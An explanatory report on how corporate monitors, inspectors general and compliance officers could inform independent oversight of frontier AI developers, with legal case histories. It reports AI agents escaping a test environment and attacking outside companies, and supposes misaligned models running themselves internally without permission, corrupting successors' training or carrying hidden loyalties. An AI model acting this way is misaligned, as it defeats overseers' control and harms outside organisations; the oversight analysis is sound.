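# Corporate monitors, inspectors general and compliance officers as models for overseeing AI developers

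## What an independent overseer is, and why one is proposed for AI developers

An independent overseer is a person or team that examines an organisation's conduct, from inside or alongside it, and does not answer only to its management. Governments and courts have relied on such people for decades, mostly as corporate monitors, inspectors general and bank compliance officers. In 2026 researchers, legislators and several chief executives proposed something similar for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual name for this role is "embedded evaluator", meaning an outside AI safety assessor with access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site.

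### Three existing roles

A corporate monitor is an outsider appointed under a court order or a settlement to check, for a fixed term, whether a company complies. The company usually pays the monitor. Many monitorships result from deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file charges against a company but drop them if it meets set conditions for a set time. For example, if managers at a construction firm admit to bribing officials for road contracts, prosecutors might hold off on a trial while a monitor spends three years reading the firm's payment records, interviewing its sales staff and reporting on whether the bribes have stopped.

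An inspector general is a government official inside an agency who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and the legislature. Suppose an agency that funds school meals keeps paying a supplier for meals no child ate. The inspector general's staff compare the invoices with attendance registers and report what they find to the head of the agency and to the legislators who approve its budget. Because the legislators also see the report, an embarrassing finding is much harder to hide.

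A compliance officer works for the firm itself and checks that it follows the law and its own rules. Banks must have compliance staff, who must be independent of the departments that earn the money. If the owner of a small café starts depositing more cash than a small café could plausibly take in, the branch manager may prefer to keep a good customer. The compliance officer has to ask where the cash comes from and, if there is no good explanation, report the account to the authorities. Compliance officers are closer to a firm's daily decisions than monitors or inspectors general are, and they depend far more on their employer.

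These jobs overlap with better-known ones. A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, but generally not whether the company behaved well, so a factory that poisons a river can still publish accurate accounts. A regulator writes or enforces rules for a whole industry, mostly from outside, using what firms report and what inspectors find on visits. (Banking is a partial exception, because a resident examiner is a government supervisor who works continuously at one bank.) A whistleblower is an employee who carries information out on their own initiative, with no mandate and at some risk to their job. Overseers still need such people. Employees "help you find your blind spots", says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story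 by the American broadcaster NPR published by Boise State Public Radio.

### Four questions to ask of any overseer

An overseer's usefulness depends mostly on who appoints, pays and can remove it, what it may see, whom it reports to, and what it can compel. The table shows the usual arrangements in the United States, though details vary by settlement, agency or bank.

| Role | Who appoints, pays and can remove it | What it may see | To whom it reports | What it can compel |
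|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate monitor | Prosecutors or a court approve the choice and control the term; the company pays | Records and staff, within the terms of the settlement | Prosecutors or the court, and the company | Little directly, but prosecutors can revive the charges |
| Inspector general | The president or the agency head appoints and can remove; the public pays | The agency's records and staff | The agency head and Congress | Documents from outside the agency, by subpoena; no power to order changes |
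| Bank compliance officer | The bank does all three | The bank's transactions and records | Senior management and the board | Whatever the bank allows, plus reports to the authorities |
| Financial auditor | The board or shareholders choose; the company pays | The accounts and the records behind them | Shareholders and the board | Nothing directly, but can refuse to approve the accounts |
| Regulator | The government appoints; taxes or industry fees pay | Whatever the law lets it demand | The government, legislature or courts | Fines, orders, loss of a licence |
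| Whistleblower | Nobody appoints; the employer pays the salary and can end it | Whatever the job happens to show | Whoever will listen | Nothing |

The power to remove an overseer probably matters more than the source of its funding. A company pays its monitor but cannot simply dismiss one whose findings it dislikes, whereas a bank can dismiss its compliance officer, at some risk of trouble with its supervisors. The terms drafted so far for AI evaluators focus on ownership and money. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, more than 100 signatories ask that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, that the two do no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds that evaluators should hold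 no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's own arrangement with the consultancy Accenture seems at odds with the letter. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to infrastructure (monitoring systems, internal models, sealed test environments called sandboxes), personnel (interviews, meetings, messaging channels) and documentation (agent logs, incident reports). It proposes that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk work, and that a developer give its specific reason for refusing any request. All three kinds of access matter because each covers gaps in the others. For example, a log shows what an agent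 did, but evaluators may only learn that a second log exists by talking informally with employees.

Reporting lines range from none, to a senior safety employee, to the board, to a government body. Charnock and colleagues also want a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings simply because it dislikes them, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

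The proposals for AI are thinnest on what an overseer can compel. The policy writer Anton Leicht wants the American government to empower private evaluators, but would give them almost no authority. They would investigate and inform, and officials would decide what to do. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, doubts that inspection can do much alone. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The table suggests she is right. A monitor can also order very little, and companies listen because a prosecutor backs the monitor. An evaluator invited in by a company can only publish or resign if the company does not listen.

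### Why AI developers raise the question

Until recently, an outside check on an AI model meant a test shortly before release. The testers typically worked through an API, which let them send the model requests and read its answers but not see the systems around it. That suits a product that becomes dangerous only once customers have it, but developers use their strongest AI models internally first. Internal use means that a developer's staff or automated agents (programs in which a model acts by itself over many steps) use the developer's own models, including unreleased ones. Leicht gives the example of OpenAI, which disclosed a week after releasing GPT-6 Astra to the public that it was already running a better model internally on famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

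Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. A model whose aims differ from its developer's might, for example, set itself running inside the company without permission, or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Testing the finished product would be too late to prevent either.

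Testers also cannot see much of the evidence. It includes usage logs, which record who ran which model and with what instructions, permissions and results, and internal decisions about how to set up a training run or respond to an alarm. Even the developer may not read these records in time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the incident, says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. These are one side's allegations, but if they are true, an outsider without access to the logs could not have noticed earlier.

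Information that reaches outsiders has usually passed through the company first. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. The same developers then approved which of that information METR could disclose. Some secrecy is reasonable because, as Anthropic points out, some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The need for secrecy is probably the best argument for an overseer over a simple duty to publish, since an overseer bound to confidentiality can read what the public cannot and still report a conclusion.

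By late 2026 agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems, and the chief executives of both companies had promised to give evaluators access. That access remained voluntary, and so did the accord on internal and external auditors that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September. In December Congress still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

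Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could expose trade secrets, come across improprieties that lead to lawsuits, and take up staff time. They answer that nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already live with inspectors on site. A deeper worry is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Leicht expects a government mandate to help, because evaluators who no longer need an invitation can risk annoying the company. That seems plausible, but a mandate would not prevent friendships or remove the prospect of a job at the company, and he concedes that this social kind of capture would remain an open problem. Broadband Breakfast reports two further concerns from a paper that Bogen co-wrote: "regulatory moats", meaning rules that shield established firms from newcomers, and a focus on catastrophe that may miss harms to civil rights.

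### When the people to watch run the company

Most of these proposals assume that somebody at the top would want to know about a problem. But a chief executive and a few senior colleagues could use an unreleased model for their own ends, such as spying on rivals or building a hidden loyalty to themselves into the next model. They hire the security team and can decide who holds which permissions, how long the company keeps its logs and which alerts staff follow up. Ordinary corporate fraud needs clerks and salespeople, any of whom may refuse to take part or tell someone, but a sufficiently capable model could do much of their work.

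The existing roles are not equally suited to cases where a company's executives are the problem. A monitor answers to prosecutors, whom the executives do not control, and an inspector general can turn to the legislature. A compliance officer reports to superiors within the company, who may well be the people under suspicion. Charnock and colleagues recommend that AI evaluators first raise concerns with a senior safety employee, take serious or unresolved ones to the board or a similar body, and turn to government only where other mechanisms have failed. This route is sensible for a flaw in monitoring software. But where the executives are the problem, the senior employee is their subordinate, so much depends on how independent the board is.

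Contact with staff raises the same difficulty. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. The rule may well exist to protect secrets, but it would also let a guilty executive find out which employees had approached the assessors.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

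As of late 2026, nobody appears to have imposed an overseer with full inside access on a frontier developer. Any judgement about how one would fare has to rely on evidence from other settings, which varies a good deal in what it can establish.

A case history follows one overseer through one organisation and can show what can happen and how. If executives deceived a monitor for a year, for example, the case shows that monitors can be fooled, and its details show who withheld what. Case histories are a poor guide to how often overseers fail, because failures attract journalists and official inquiries, while a monitor who quietly did the job may leave only a confidential report. A collection of famous cases will therefore tend to overstate failure.

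Statistical comparisons can measure how often companies reoffend with and without monitors, but prosecutors do not assign monitors at random. Suppose they settle with 100 companies and assign monitors to the 40 with the worst records. Over five years, 12 of those 40 reoffend (30%), as do 9 of the other 60 (15%). If half of the 40 would have reoffended without a monitor, the monitors kept eight companies from reoffending, but comparing the two percentages makes monitors look harmful. Researchers can adjust for differences such as size or past offences, but only if someone recorded them. A better overseer also finds more wrongdoing, which can make a company's record look worse.

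Frontier developers would also provide too few cases to measure an overseer's effect. Suppose there are six such companies, each with a 2% chance per year of serious misuse by its leaders. Over a decade, the expected number of incidents would be about 1.2 without an overseer and 0.6 with one who halves the risk, a difference too small for any statistical method to detect reliably.

Randomised experiments address the selection problem by assigning overseers, or the rules they work under, by lottery. With enough subjects, the groups start out alike on average, so any later difference too large to be chance comes from the treatment. The detection problem also shrinks if the experimenters measure conduct themselves, for instance by re-testing a sample of what the auditors checked. But lotteries need many similar subjects, such as small factories or local building projects. A result about how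 pay affects an auditor's honesty there is little evidence of whether the same auditor could catch a chief executive who controls the logs.

Early pilots at AI developers have been very small. Charnock and colleagues describe two. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The pilots show that outsiders can find things a company missed, at least when the company invites them in. Neither pilot tested what happens when management wants the overseer to fail.

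Legal analysis can establish that a court or agency has a certain power and roughly where its limits lie, but not whether officials would use that power against a company the government depends on. Threat analysis works through the ways an insider might get around a given oversight arrangement. It can prove that a design has a flaw. For example, if the executives under suspicion can delete the logs, it makes no difference how carefully someone reviews them. Threat analysis cannot estimate how likely anyone is to exploit a flaw, and it will miss whatever its writers failed to imagine.

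## Case histories of corporate monitors

American prosecutors have placed monitors in companies since the mid-1990s, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2008), and judges have appointed similar overseers in civil cases. Companies have fought their monitors in court and lobbied officials to remove them, so these cases give some idea of which arrangements survive when management is hostile.

### How a monitorship works

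A monitorship starts with a legal document. In a criminal case this is usually a guilty plea, a deferred prosecution agreement or a non-prosecution agreement, which is a deal between prosecutors and the company with no charges filed. In a civil case a judge may order oversight after a trial, or a regulator may write it into a settlement. The document sets the monitor's term, powers and subject, and the monitor has no authority over anything the document leaves out.

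The Criminal Division of the Justice Department selects monitors under the *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025), which Matthew Galeotti issued as head of the division. The company proposes three to five candidates and names its favourite. Each candidate certifies that they have no ties to the company and have not worked for it in the past two years, and the company promises not to hire the monitor for at least two years afterwards. Prosecutors interview the company's candidates and recommend one to a committee of four officials, one of whom specialises in ethics. The office of the deputy attorney general, the department's second-in-command, makes the final decision.

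The monitor then writes a work plan and a budget. Prosecutors approve a cost estimate before each phase of the review, and they meet jointly with the company and the monitor at least twice a year.

During the review, the company normally has to open its records, sites and staff to the monitor, apart from confidential exchanges with its lawyers. At the construction firm that bribed officials, for example, the monitor might pick several hundred payments to agents, match each one to a contract, and ask the clerk who approved it what they had checked. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, a chapter of its handbook for prosecutors, says monitors should alert the department promptly if the company denies access to information or people.

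Many of the principles behind these steps come from Craig Morford's *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (2008), a memo he wrote as acting deputy attorney general. A monitor assesses whether the company's controls will prevent a repeat of the crime, but does not reinvestigate it. The monitor may report periodically to both the company and the government. The company can refuse a recommendation, but then either the company or the monitor should tell the government and pass on the company's reasons. Prosecutors may hold the refusal against the company when deciding whether it kept the agreement.

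Morford's advice on reporting new misconduct matters most when the suspects run the company. A monitor can usually choose whether to tell the company, the government or both. But Morford favoured going straight to the government, without telling the company, if the misconduct involves senior management or obstruction of justice, endangers public health or safety, or is something prosecutors could still investigate covertly. Charnock and colleagues propose nearly the opposite for AI evaluators, who would report first to a senior safety employee and last to government.

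At the end of the term, the monitor typically certifies whether the company's compliance programme is sound and working. Galeotti's rules also require the company's leaders to certify this personally, under penalty of law. Prosecutors can extend the term if the company has fallen short, or end it early if, for example, the company has left the business where the crime took place.

### The Justice Department's changing rules

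Until 2008, individual prosecutors chose monitors without formal guidance from the Justice Department. Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, had a medical device company hire John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, as its monitor. Ashcroft stood to receive between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months' work, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors; Congress Remains Skeptical* (2008). The department issued Morford's memo, which provided formal guidance, on the eve of a congressional hearing at which Ashcroft was due to testify, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008).

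Morford responded to the charge of patronage by setting procedural rules. No chief prosecutor could choose or veto a monitor alone, a committee had to consider the candidates, and the company had to promise not to hire the monitor for at least a year after the monitorship ended. He addressed cost only by asking prosecutors to weigh it against the benefits.

Later officials argued mostly about when to use monitors. Lisa Monaco, deputy attorney general under President Biden, told prosecutors in 2021 and again in a September 2022 Department of Justice memo not to presume for or against a monitor. She listed ten factors, such as whether the company had reported itself, whether it had tested its controls, and whether senior managers had approved or ignored the crime. She also wanted each agreement to explain why prosecutors had required a monitor. In March 2023 the department added these rules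 to its handbook.

The second Trump administration was more sceptical of monitorships. In April 2025 Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* reported that officials had paused them while Todd Blanche, the new deputy attorney general, had them reviewed. Companies and their monitors separately argued to senior officials for or against continuing. The Justice Department had already released Glencore, a Swiss commodities firm guilty of bribery and market manipulation, from its two monitors. Nicodemus, in *Glencore compliance monitorships ended early by DOJ*, writes that the monitorships ended more than a year early, but according to Radical Compliance's blog post *DOJ Monitorship Policy Disappears*, they had only about another month to run.

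Galeotti's memo of May 2025 kept monitors available but made them harder to justify. Prosecutors now ask whether a repeat of the crime would significantly affect American interests, whether a regulator could do the job instead, how good the company's compliance programme is, and whether the company can test it without outside help. The monitor's costs must be proportionate to the crime and to the company's profits and size, and hourly rates are capped. Galeotti also argued that the personal certifications give leaders a strong incentive to comply without a monitor. This argument is least convincing when the leaders are the offenders, because an executive who would misuse an AI model would probably sign a false certificate as well. The test of whether a regulator could do the job would favour a monitor at a frontier developer, since no American regulator supervises these companies as closely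 as bank supervisors watch banks.

The department also began to review all of the Criminal Division's existing corporate agreements for early termination, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Criminal Division Announces White Collar Enforcement Plan*. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) reports that in 2025 the department ended several monitorships early but kept the monitor at TD Bank.

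In March 2026 the department issued a policy for all corporate criminal cases. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully will not get a monitor. Most "near misses" will not get one either, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. These include companies that cooperate and repair the damage but whose reports do not count as voluntary. Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026) notes that prosecutors keep their discretion in the remaining cases. The handbook still had the rule against presumptions in July 2026. But Chemerinsky and McCarthy, writing from the defence side in *How DOJ Is Approaching Monitorship After Signaling Limits* (2026), interpret the policy as a signal that prosecutors should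 impose monitors only in limited circumstances.

A monitor can lose authority for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. States may fill part of the gap. Radical Compliance reports that in 2025 New York's financial regulator made the payments firm Block hire a monitor for a year.

### Who held power over the overseer in five cases

The table gives answers to the four questions about overseers for five well-known cases. The Boeing entry describes the monitor that prosecutors proposed in 2024, who never took office.

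| Case | Who appointed, paid and could remove the overseer | What it could see | To whom it reported | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's technical committee, 2002–2011 | Microsoft and the government each chose one member, and those two chose a third; Microsoft paid; the government could seek a replacement | Source code, systems, documents, staff | The federal and state governments that had sued | Nothing directly; the government could go back to the judge |
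| Apple's monitor, 2013–2015 | The judge appointed and could remove; Apple paid | Documents and staff relevant to antitrust compliance | The judge, the governments that had sued, and Apple | Nothing directly; the judge could enforce |
| HSBC's monitor, 2013–2017 | Prosecutors approved and could replace; HSBC paid | Records and staff worldwide, within local secrecy laws | Prosecutors, bank regulators and HSBC | Nothing directly; prosecutors could revive the charges |
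| Facebook's privacy assessor, 2012–2019 | Facebook chose and paid; a regulator approved | Mostly what Facebook supplied about its privacy programme | Facebook and the regulator | Nothing |
| Boeing's proposed monitor, 2024 | Prosecutors would have chosen, with input from Boeing; Boeing would have paid | Boeing's programme for preventing fraud | Prosecutors, with a public summary | Very little |

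### Microsoft: experts with the source code

In 2002 a federal judge set the terms for ending a long antitrust case against Microsoft over its Windows software. Microsoft had to license to competitors the protocols, or communication rules, that Windows computers used to exchange data with Microsoft's servers. It also had to document the protocols well enough for a rival's engineers to build products that worked with Windows. A lawyer would have struggled to judge whether the documentation was good enough, so the court's order created a committee of three software experts, who could hire staff at Microsoft's expense.

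The committee had a permanent office on Microsoft's campus. Its members could interview any employee, copy documents, use the company's systems and study the source code under a confidentiality agreement. Competitors could bring complaints to them. The committee's engineers compared the documentation with the messages that Windows computers actually sent, and tried to write working software from the documentation alone. Whenever this failed, they could tell Microsoft exactly what was wrong or missing. They found so many problems that Microsoft began rewriting much of the documentation in 2006. The order should have expired after five years, but the judge extended it in stages until May 2011, largely because the documentation was not ready.

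The order also barred committee members from speaking publicly about their work or testifying in court, and it barred the government from using their findings as evidence. So if Microsoft had refused to fix an error, the government would have had to prove the violation again with its own evidence.

The Microsoft committee succeeded at its narrow task, although better documentation for rival engineers does not prove that competition recovered. Its task was also easier than watching executives. The committee could find errors in the documentation by comparing it with how Windows behaved, which Microsoft could not hide from anyone with a Windows computer. An executive who misuses an unreleased model may leave evidence only in logs that the executive's subordinates control.

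### Apple: a fight over fees and scope

In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. Senior executives had negotiated the scheme themselves, and Cote doubted that they had learned anything from the case. That October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, for two years to assess Apple's antitrust policies and training.

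Apple objected almost at once. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour and sent a bill of about $138,000 for roughly his first two weeks. He asked to meet senior executives and directors. Apple argued that he should wait until it had finished revising its policies, and accused him of running a general investigation. Bromwich told the court that he had received far less access than in his earlier monitorships. In January 2014 Cote refused to remove him.

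An appeals court declined to suspend the monitorship but specified that Bromwich could ask only for documents and interviews relevant to his assigned task. In 2015 the same court upheld Cote's decision to keep him, though its judges criticised him for filing a sworn statement that supported the government's side. That October, the Justice Department recommended that the monitorship end on schedule. It said that Apple had much improved its compliance programme but had never embraced a cooperative relationship with the monitor.

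Apple could not dismiss Bromwich, and this probably decided the outcome. If Apple had hired him voluntarily as a consultant, it would have dismissed him within weeks. But Apple's litigation used up months of his two-year term, and a company with similar resources could delay an AI overseer in the same way. If each dispute over access took three months to settle, the company could release a new model before the overseer had seen the records of the last one.

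### HSBC: reports the public could not read

The British bank HSBC admitted in December 2012 that its poor controls had allowed drug traffickers to launder at least $881 million through its American business. It agreed to pay about $1.9 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, became its monitor in 2013 and led a large team that reviewed the bank's operations around the world.

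In a 2015 letter to the court, prosecutors summarised Cherkasky's latest report, which ran to about 1,000 pages. He found that HSBC had made progress, but too slowly, and that senior managers in part of its American business had resisted criticism from the bank's own auditors. The public learned of these findings only because prosecutors chose to summarise them.

John Gleeson, the judge who had approved the agreement, had asked for the full report and kept it under seal. Hubert Moore, a customer in a dispute with HSBC over his mortgage, wrote to ask for a copy, and in 2016 Gleeson ordered the release of an edited version. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed, arguing that publication would discourage bank employees from speaking frankly to the monitor and show criminals where the bank's defences were weak.

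In July 2017 the appeals court sided with HSBC and the prosecutors and kept the monitor's report sealed. The public has a right to see documents that help a court do its work, but the judges concluded that prosecutors, not courts, supervise a deferred prosecution agreement, at least unless someone shows that the prosecutors have behaved improperly. Judge Gleeson therefore had no supervisory work for the report to help with. Because the decision depended on who supervises such agreements, it would not necessarily cover an overseer whom a judge had appointed.

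Prosecutors dropped the charges against HSBC in December 2017. Three years later, journalists working from leaked bank documents reported that the bank had moved about $80 million for a fraudulent investment scheme in 2013 and 2014, and had kept moving money after learning of the fraud. The monitor's reports were sealed, so the public could not check whether he had noticed the transfers.

### Facebook: controls that passed

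In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, finalised a settlement with Facebook over claims that it had misled users about their privacy. Facebook had to commission an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. It chose the accounting firm PwC, and the regulator approved the choice.

PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough in the two years to February 2017. But in December 2015 Facebook had learned from the press that the maker of a personality quiz had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The quiz had collected information on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken it but had a friend who had. After this became a scandal in March 2018, the regulator released a heavily redacted version of PwC's report, which did not mention the affair.

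PwC could pass the controls because assessors in this kind of review start from management's own description of the controls and check that they exist and run as described. If a company lists a control under which staff review every complaint about an outside app, an assessor can confirm that they do so without checking whether apps that have drawn no complaints are selling data. In PwC's defence, the quiz had collected most of its data before the period in question, and the order did not require PwC to look for misuse. Whether Facebook told PwC what it had learned in 2015 is not public.

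In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accepted a stricter order. The assessor must now do its own fact-finding, sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on management's word. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the regulator can remove one it distrusts. In 2023 the regulator announced that the new assessor had found many gaps in the company's privacy programme. This suggests that the terms of the job matter a great deal, although the scandal and the size of the fine may also have made everyone more careful.

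### Boeing: no monitor, then nearly one

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing accepted a deferred prosecution agreement over a charge that two of its pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Prosecutors did not require a monitor because they judged that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not taken part. They instead let Boeing report on its own progress for three years.

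Two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors was due to end, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put in place a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing's own reports had evidently not led them to act sooner. A monitor who tested the programme might have exposed the problem earlier, though nobody can say whether that would also have prevented the faulty assembly that caused the blowout.

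In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and to accept a monitor for three years. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, rejected the deal that December. Bloomberg Law reports that he cited a clause that made diversity and inclusion a factor in selecting the monitor. He also objected that the court would have almost no role in choosing or supervising the monitor, and that Boeing could ignore the monitor's advice without breaching its probation.

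In May 2025, under the new administration, the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing instead of proposing a stronger monitor clause. Boeing promised to hire a compliance consultant, whom it would choose and pay itself. No judge supervises the consultant. Judge O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, but wrote that he disagreed with the department's view of the public interest. He found it odd that a company that had failed to reform on its own should now reform with the help of a consultant it chose. Relatives of the victims had opposed both deals and could delay the second in court, but they had no power to require a monitor.

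### The case against monitors, and the replies

Companies' main complaint about monitors is their cost. Glencore paid $142 million for its two monitors in 2023 and 2024, or roughly $97,000 a day for each, according to Bloomberg Law's calculation from the company's annual reports. Galeotti adds that monitors can interfere with lawful business. Supporters can reply that Glencore's settlement exceeded $1 billion and that monitors protect people who never signed the agreement. A frontier developer that spends tens of billions of dollars a year could also afford a monitor as expensive as Glencore's.

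Rate caps and budgets are a reasonable response to padded bills, but they cause a problem when executives are the suspects. The monitor must send each cost estimate to the company as well as to prosecutors, so a request for money to examine the chief executive's use of a model would probably alert the chief executive. An overseer of an AI developer would need a reserve that it could spend without notifying the company.

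The complaint about patronage has been harder to settle since the Ashcroft contract. Committees and conflict checks make it difficult for one prosecutor to reward a friend, but they do less to stop monitors who want future work from avoiding a reputation for toughness. Companies now draw up the list of candidates, so they may leave a demanding monitor off the next one. Prosecutors can reject a whole list, but they can only consider the people the company has proposed. One remedy would be to let the government or a court draw up the list.

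The Department of Justice publishes the names of many monitors in its *Monitorships* list, but their reports usually stay confidential. Critics of this secrecy point to HSBC, where the judges' reasoning leaves the public to trust prosecutors, who may have their own reasons to declare a settlement a success. The usual defence, that employees speak more openly in confidence, is plausible but does not justify withholding everything, and some monitors do report in public. In June 2026 the court-appointed monitor of the United Auto Workers, an American trade union, filed a report concluding that the union's president had stripped an official of his responsibilities for refusing to do the president favours (Brill, 2026, *Monitor Says UAW Prez Retaliated Against VP For Favor Snub*). A union is easier to understand than an AI laboratory, but the case shows that an overseer can accuse an organisation's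 leader while that leader is still in office.

Apple complained of scope creep, a problem Morford had anticipated. He wanted a monitor's duties to be no broader than needed to address the risk of repeated misconduct, but warned that a mandate could also be too narrow to be useful. The Facebook case supports his warning, because an assessor who checked only the listed controls passed a programme that had failed to protect millions of people. A narrow mandate would be especially risky for AI developers, since the next misuse may not resemble the last. If a court appointed a monitor after a cyberattack by a developer's agents, the monitor might have no right to ask who had changed the training data for the next model. It might be better to define the mandate by the systems the overseer may inspect, such as every model in internal use, than by the offence that led to the appointment.

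### What helped overseers see technical material

The Microsoft committee and Facebook's first assessor both examined software companies, but only the committee found its company's important technical failings. Its members were engineers who could read the code themselves. Morford had noted in 2008 that technical or scientific experts may suit some monitorships better than lawyers. The committee also examined the product itself, so it did not have to rely on Microsoft's account of it. Its members turned the vague question of the documentation's quality into a concrete test by trying to build software from it.

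Complaints from competitors gave the committee another source of information that Microsoft did not control. PwC had no such source, although a journalist had already found the misuse of Facebook's data. An AI overseer could similarly hear from outside researchers, customers and victims of attacks, and from employees if they could contact it without their managers knowing.

The committee needed years to learn the system and see its corrections through. Microsoft could not simply wait for the order to expire, because the judge was willing to extend it. AI developers replace their models every few months, so their overseers would need access that carries over automatically to each new model and staff who already understand the technology.

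A monitor can't review records that no longer exist. Monaco's memo told prosecutors to consider whether companies preserve work messages on personal phones and on apps that delete messages automatically, because investigators had trouble recovering them. At an AI developer, the duty to keep usage logs would have to start before anyone suspected wrongdoing, and someone other than the executives whose conduct the logs record would have to control their deletion.

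## Case histories of inspectors general

An inspector general's office is permanent and answers partly to Congress, whereas a corporate monitor leaves when the settlement ends. More than 70 American federal bodies have an inspector general. Agency heads and presidents have dismissed inspectors general, withheld records from them and kept a complaint from reaching Congress. These episodes show roughly how far a statute can protect an overseer from the people in charge.

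### How the Inspector General Act works

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 after a run of frauds in federal programmes. Agencies already employed auditors, but many of them reported to the managers whose work they checked. In each of a dozen agencies, the Act moved them into a single office under an inspector general, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. In the Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump's firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency*, A. Sprightley Ryan, a former inspector general, calls the role "an internal cop and an internal auditor".

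An inspector general might suspect an agency official of protecting a supplier that was paid for school meals no child ate. The agency head has general supervision over the inspector general but normally can't stop an audit or investigation. The inspector general's staff have a right to the agency's records, and they can subpoena the supplier's invoices and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Employees who refuse to answer their questions risk discipline, but the official could avoid an interview by resigning, because most inspectors general can't subpoena testimony. Inspectors general pass evidence of crimes to prosecutors and otherwise can only recommend changes.

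The inspector general writes a report twice a year for the agency head, who must send it to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not edit the text. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the inspector general can send the agency head a seven-day letter, which the head must pass to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general seldom send one, probably because the threat is usually enough.

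The Act also forbids agencies to give an inspector general programmes to run, because the office would then audit its own work. An AI evaluator who helped build a developer's monitoring software would have the same conflict when judging whether the software works.

At a few agencies with sensitive work, including the Departments of Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security, the head can block an inspector general's inquiry that touches on matters such as military plans, intelligence or open criminal cases. Congress must be told of the block and the reasons for it. These agencies resemble an AI developer more than an agency that runs school meals does, because they hold secrets whose release could do real damage. A developer would surely ask for a similar exception, which would be much safer if each use had to be reported to someone outside the company.

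Congress has strengthened the Act several times, usually after somebody found a way around it.

| Year | Main change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | New offices at Justice, Treasury and many smaller bodies, where the body's head often chooses the inspector general | Gaps in the original list |
| 2008 | The president must give Congress 30 days' written notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general; a new council coordinates the offices | Complaints of political pressure |
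| 2016 | Access to agency records despite other laws, unless Congress expressly limits it | The FBI's refusals, described below |
| 2022 | Reasons for removal must be detailed and specific to the case; limits on suspensions and on who can fill a vacancy temporarily | Dismissals in 2020 |

Under these changes, the president has to wait before removing an inspector general and explain the removal, but does not need a good reason for it.

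### The FBI withholds its records

The 1978 Act entitled inspectors general to "all records", and until 2010 the FBI generally gave the Justice Department's inspector general what he asked for. That year the bureau's lawyers began to argue that other laws limited this access. Separate statutes and rules protect grand jury testimony, wiretap recordings and credit reports, and none clearly made an exception for inspectors general. FBI staff began screening files before releasing them and withheld some.

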